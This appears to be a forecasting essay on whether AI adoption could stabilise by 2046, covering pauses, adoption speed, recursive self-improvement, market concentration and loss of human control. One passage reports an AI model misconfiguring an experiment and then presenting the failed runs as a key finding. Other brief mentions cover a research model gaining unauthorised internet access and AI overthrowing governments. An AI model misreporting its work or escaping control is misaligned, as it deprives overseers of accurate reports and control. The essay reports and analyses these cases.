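Companies or governments could also stop progress deliberately. OpenAI (November 2026) says in "Managing frontier AI risk" that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, eleven days is about a tenth of a doubling, and other companies carried on during the pause.

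Some people want a much longer halt. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing more advanced models ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", Claims Journal, November 2026). A victory would stop only companies within reach of American law.

Even a worldwide pause would settle the use of AI only if it lasted. With a λ of 0.2, a two-year pause would let practice close about a third of the gap, but the gap would widen again once progress resumed. For use to pass the test for 2046, a pause would have to begin by about 2030 and still be in force in 2046. Governments might maintain one that long if they considered more advanced AI too dangerous, but each would have to trust the others not to secretly train better models.

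### When better models stop mattering

Use could settle while models keep improving if people no longer need the improvements. This happened with recorded sound. Compact discs can reproduce every pitch that people can hear. Around 2000, electronics companies introduced two successors with more detailed sound, Super Audio CD and DVD-Audio. Few people bought either, and many switched to MP3 files, which often sounded worse but were easier to copy and carry.

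Something similar may already be true of AI for simple tasks. A tourist who wants to read a menu has little use for a translation app better than today's. Once frontier AI is good enough for a task, further progress no longer widens the gap for that task. Practice can then catch up in 2.3/λ years, just as if progress had stopped.

More demanding work has not reached this point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

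A rough calculation suggests when AI might be good enough for a full day's work. Suppose employers want an agent that completes eight-hour jobs 99 percent of the time, and that errors are equally likely at every moment of a job. The agent would need a time horizon of about 550 hours at METR's 50 percent success rate. Reaching that from 27 hours would take a little over four doublings, or until early 2028 at the current pace. If OpenAI's 16-minute horizon for real tasks is the better starting point, it would take more than nine doublings. At an illustrative pace of one doubling a year, that would take until 2036.

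If λ is 0.2, practice would then take another 11.5 years to catch up. Use of AI for day-long jobs would settle in about 2040 on the faster path, just in time for the test, and in about 2048 on the slower one.

This assumes that employers would not ask for more. Once an agent can reliably do a day's work, a manager may want it to run a month-long project, which again raises the question of who checks the result. A product can also keep changing after people stop caring about one kind of improvement. Most listeners to recorded music had stopped caring about sound quality by 2000, but they have since moved from discs to downloads and then to streaming. AI could likewise become clever enough for most people and still change because it gets cheaper, moves into new devices or learns to do physical work.

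### Rivals who answer each other

For some uses, no level of ability is enough, because what matters is being better than somebody else. Suppose two companies are in court, and the quality of their legal work is a for one side and b for the other. A standard way to model such a contest gives the first side this chance of winning:

chance of winning = a / (a + b)

If each side's chance of winning a lawsuit is proportional to the quality of its work, two sides whose work is equally good each have a 50 percent chance. When one side buys an AI system that doubles the quality of its work, its chance rises to 67 percent, then falls back to 50 percent when the other side buys the same system. Neither side can safely go back to the old way of working, and each has the same reason to buy the next system. Litigators can therefore stop upgrading only when their opponents do, whereas accountants can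 stop once the accounts are correct.

Computer security works in much the same way. A bank that kept its 2035 defences would be safe in 2045 only if criminals also kept their 2035 tools. In advertising, financial trading and military planning too, the level of capability users need rises as the best models improve, so no model stays good enough.

Rules can limit such contests. American federal courts normally allow each side 25 written questions to an opponent and ten depositions (interviews under oath), even if its lawyers could produce more. Judges could set similar limits on what parties do with AI. In security, programmers can use mathematical proofs to rule out whole classes of flaws, which would leave attackers with less to find even if their tools improved.

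Rivalry also does not always change how people work. Antivirus companies have updated their products constantly for decades to keep up with new viruses, but office workers still use them in much the same way and rarely notice the updates. Even during an arms race, a law firm that replaced its AI system every year would pass the test for 2046 if its lawyers' work stayed the same, but not if each new system took over work that lawyers had still been doing the year before.

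## Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. A law firm that buys a new agent could have it convert the old case files, write instructions for the staff and answer their questions. When industry adopted electric motors, engineers had to draw up plans for new factories, and managers, builders and toolmakers had to carry them out, which is partly why the rebuilding took decades. If AI supplies much of the labour that its own adoption requires, the pace of earlier technologies may be a poor guide.

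### Adoption as a number of hours

Fitting a technology into an organisation takes skilled work, such as rewriting software, moving data and redesigning procedures. Few people can do this work, so firms spread it over years. AI agents could do it cheaply, in large numbers and around the clock. A project would then finish sooner, and the next one might take even less time because the agents would have improved.

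How much time a firm saves depends on what the agents cannot do. Suppose an insurer needs ten years to reorganise around AI. Eight of these go on skilled work by its small team, and two on waiting for a regulator's approval and for old contracts to run out. If agents do a share a of the skilled work, and their part takes almost no time, then:

total years = (1 − a) × 8 + 2

| Share of skilled work automated | Years of work left for people | Years of waiting | Total |
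|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When 95 percent of the work is automated, waiting makes up five sixths of the total time, and even a perfect model could save only another five months. With the same share automated, a hospital with four years of work and six of waiting would still need 6.2 years.

Faster adoption would make it easier for AI use to settle by 2046. If practice takes ten years to close 90 percent of its gap with the best models, progress in AI has to stop by late 2031 for use to be calm from December 2041. If it takes 2.4 years, progress can continue until mid-2039, but it still has to stop, because practice never catches up with models that keep improving.

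AI labour is not always cheap, either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that, by the end of August, the top tenth of its researchers by AI use were each using more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $1.75 million each. An AI company may find this worthwhile, but a small insurer probably would not.

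### A new machine or a new colleague

People who expect a slow transition can point to the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines, but factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a century to appear. The back-and-forth motion of Newcomen's engine suited a pump but could not turn a wheel, so some early factories used an engine to pump water back upstream to drive a waterwheel again. The engine also burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to move itself.

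Engineers solved these problems one at a time, and each solution opened up some uses but not others. Two hundred years after Newcomen, many farmers still ploughed with horses, because steam engines were too heavy for the soil. Tractors became common only after the internal combustion engine arrived. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, since goods still had to get to and from the station. AI may likewise need a separate improvement for each kind of work. The most obvious one at present is better reliability.

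The usual argument that AI can speed up its own adoption is that it will become less like a machine and more like a new colleague. Somebody has to install a steam engine, but an educated immigrant with some initiative finds a job, asks how things work and looks for useful work. An economy may therefore take decades to absorb a new machine but only months to absorb a capable person. Replacing workers can also be quicker than helping them. An illustrator may spend years mastering new software, while a publisher can switch from commissioning illustrators to using an image generator in a day.

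But many immigrants start with odd jobs, and a foreign surgeon may wait years for a licence to operate. Employers also tend to give newcomers responsibility gradually. AI would face similar delays, though perhaps less often. Every surgeon needs a separate licence, but once a regulator had approved a model for one hospital, thousands of identical copies could start work elsewhere.

The comparison also requires AI that can work without close direction. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that economists are wrong to think of future AI as a kind of machinery. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could start and run companies, learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. The essay concedes that no such AI existed at the time of writing, and that a language model asked to run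 a company for years would "crash and burn".

### Laboratories, governments and armies

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project accepts that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can. It does not expect them to matter much, because its forecast depends mainly on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

AI companies know the technology better than anyone and face little regulation, so they can use each new model at once. The AI Futures Project expects this to lead to recursive self-improvement between about 2027 and 2035. The resulting systems could then help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over research gradually. The project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that progress can still be extremely fast without one.

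The evidence on governments and armies is limited. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. These figures show that officials have access to AI, but not that they have reorganised anything around it.

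The evidence about AI companies is much better. According to Anthropic figures that Patel quotes, Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

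If the AI Futures Project is right, slow adoption in hospitals and courts is weak evidence against a fast transition, because the early stages would happen inside a few companies. A hospital might finish approving an AI system from 2026 just as far more capable systems arrived. The project concedes that factories face more barriers, since manufacturers would need to build robots and refit their plants, but it doesn't think these barriers will last long.

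### Trying to automate an office

Epoch AI has tested how well AI does ordinary skilled work by giving models tasks from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. If a human employee had handed in any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes.

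The models did better at well-defined jobs, such as programming and data analysis, than at jobs that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI system that made such mistakes while improving its successor would need close supervision.

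Epoch AI published another round in November. The six models included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but as Hong found, none met the standard for employees either.

A model that scores 65 percent gives a firm much less than 65 percent of the possible benefit, because a person still has to find and fix the remaining faults. The larger gain comes when the firm can stop checking. Epoch AI has reached this point with one task, making basic charts, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the required standard. Adoption could therefore look slow for years and then speed up abruptly as models reach that standard on many tasks at about the same time.

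Office work also means keeping track of several duties at once. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, and 13 of the other models less than 20 percent. If success on one day did not affect the next, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about one time in six.

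Agents have made more progress with old software, a practical obstacle to adoption. A model that can see a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can work with an insurer's thirty-year-old claims system without anyone rewriting it first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model updating customer records and installing and testing programs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, it scored 72.6 percent in simulations that allowed about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and needed about 75 minutes. After extensive use, the newsletter Latent Space judged GPT-6 Astra fully capable of working as an "AI Engineer", someone who builds AI into products. That is an early tester's impression, and there seems to be no good study of how much time such agents save when a firm replaces a large system.

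Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that a fifth of workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. The most common was analysing data, which 7.1 percent mentioned. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but he points out that most jobs also involve dealing with other people and the physical world.

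### Two forecasts from November 2026

If recursive self-improvement happens soon, it could close these gaps quickly. On 13 November, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer.

AI's success in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Models have solved famous problems but show little sign of producing deep new questions or new branches of the subject. Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and agents can search for one by trying a great many ideas.

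In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models couldn't take over office work because their weak ability to learn limits how productive they are. Patel forecasts that AI will first automate AI research, which will then produce models good enough for the rest of the economy.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could improve itself enormously without much more computing power or new data from the outside world.

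| Forecaster | Chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 10–20% | Even odds of full automation by 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

They disagree about whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose AI takes twelve months to double the efficiency of its own research. If each later doubling takes 30 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take a little over three years. If each takes 30 percent longer, they take about 43 years. Both cases look the same at the end of the first year, so the recent acceleration at Anthropic cannot show which one is happening. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that the process would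 continue through gains of many factors of ten.

An early explosion would leave more time for AI use to settle by 2046 than a late one. If Patel is right, about 16 years would remain before 2046 once AI matches the best experts. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, six years would remain, with only one before the test period begins in late 2041. A forecaster who expects slower progress therefore has less reason to expect AI use to be stable in that period, unless full automation comes well after 2046.

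AI researchers' views on adoption also seem to have shifted, based on the large survey of the field. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The expected delay between the two therefore fell from 104 years to 69.

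### What cheaper thinking leaves unchanged

The two-year wait in the insurer's case is an example of a delay that extra intelligence does not easily shorten. If doctors want to know whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Builders can get better plans from AI, but they still have to wait for concrete to harden.

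Permission to use AI also takes time, because people may refuse to let AI grant it. A speaker at the Hoover Institution suspects that AI could write better laws for AI than humans, but doubts that people will let it. The speaker expects humans to draft these laws with AI's help, and government lawyers to be in demand for the foreseeable future. A company's board may also want a new system to handle a full financial year before trusting it with the accounts.

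The AI Futures Project replies that nobody knows how much experience a capable AI system would need. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and future AI might learn at least as efficiently as a teenager. This is a good answer when the delay comes from collecting data, since a system that learns from fewer examples needs fewer experiments, but it is weaker when each experiment takes a long time. Better predictions could spare drug companies many failed trials, but they would not shorten a successful five-year trial.

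Governments can shorten some waits. In 2020 they authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the start of development, partly by letting manufacturers overlap stages that normally follow one another. Governments that fear falling behind a rival country could speed up the adoption of AI in the same way, first in their armed forces and perhaps later in hospitals. The wait in the insurer's case could therefore be shortened too, though that depends on political decisions that AI companies cannot make alone.

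People also need time to change their minds. In a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo accepts that AI systems thinking a hundred times faster than humans would not produce a century of social progress in a year, because humans would still think at their usual speed. Advice from AI would help them change faster than they do now, so he expects a pace somewhere in between, which would still seem very rapid to the people living through it.

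### After a fast transition

A fast transition could leave a stable world by 2046 if governments limited what came next. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Kokotajlo's group, proposes something similar. The United States and China would ban rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish their research, and inspectors would check that both countries complied. In the mid-2030s, AI development would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts so that researchers could learn to make more powerful systems safe. Superintelligence would arrive in about 2040.

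Even this slower path would probably not pass the test for 2046. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the economy doubles about once a year and only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by 2036 or 2037. Superintelligence would then arrive just before the test period. The plan does allow the pause to continue indefinitely if the safety problems remain unsolved, which would give AI use longer to settle. But the paper puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at only 5 to 20 percent. It also predicts that even if AI stayed at its 2026 level, it would bring twenty years of change on the scale of the internet's, lasting until 2046.

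A few companies or governments might instead gain lasting control over AI. In August, Patel (2026) and the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI were on course to control most of the world's usable computing power. The two companies earn more from each chip than their competitors do, so they can outbid them for new ones. Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies could privately choose the values of everyone's AI, and that whoever commanded superintelligent robot armies would hold the real power.

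A small group with enough control over AI could keep the same products and laws in place for decades. AI use would then count as settled, even if most people hated the result. But if two companies shared that control and still competed, they would have reason to keep changing their products. Control by a few would therefore bring stability only if one of them won or they agreed to stop competing.

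Humans might also lose control altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano also gives even odds of a disastrous outcome if companies press ahead as fast as they can. If humans lost control, the test for 2046 would have little meaning, because it asks how people and firms choose to use AI. AI systems might keep the world as it was or keep changing it fast, and a survey of office workers would be a poor way to find out which.

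The LessWrong essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* gives a reason to expect change to continue even if people stay in control. When a market settles, supply and demand balance at a steady price. AGI might prevent this because it combines a feature of workers with a feature of manufactured goods. Like workers, AI systems could always find more useful work to do, even as their number grew. Like manufactured goods, they would become cheaper as companies made more of them. Companies would therefore keep finding it profitable to build more, and AI systems could do the building. The essay compares this to an automated factory that builds a copy of itself, after which both factories build more.

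This growth would slow if land, energy or raw materials ran short, or if governments restricted it. People's use of AI could also settle while the AI economy kept growing, just as households use power sockets the same way however many power stations there are. But more capable AI would speed up research as well as adoption. If both became twice as fast, everyday practice would be as far behind the best models as before, and people would have to change their habits twice as quickly.

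### Several transitions instead of one

AI may overtake people at different times in different fields, which the phrase "the transition" obscures. A field can begin with humans clearly ahead, go through a period when humans and AI do best together, and end with AI doing best alone. Chess has been through all three stages. Programming is now in the middle one, and global supply chains have combined human and machine decisions for decades. Some fields may never reach the last stage.

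The order in which AI transforms different areas matters because each transition changes the conditions for the next. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible sequences. An intelligence explosion in AI research might come while the rest of the world has changed very little. AI might instead transform one industry after another, giving governments and firms years of practice with capable agents before an intelligence explosion. Or it might first change how people find information and make decisions together, which could help them manage later changes or leave them badly misled. Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the first sequence, since today's AI already seems close to what some of the other transformations would need.

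Several quick transitions could keep AI use unsettled for longer than a single slow one. Suppose AI transforms five large fields, such as office work, medicine, education, manufacturing and government. Each transition lasts five years, and each starts at a random moment between December 2026 and December 2046. Any one of them then has an even chance of touching the test period, and the chance that all five miss it is:

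0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

Change in a single field might affect too few firms or workers to fail the test, so the true chance of passing would be somewhat higher. The transitions might also happen close together. If automated AI research came first and produced systems that could quickly take on everything else, all five could be over by the late 2030s. Drug trials, building work and new laws would tend to spread the transitions out, because they would delay medicine, manufacturing and government much more than office work.
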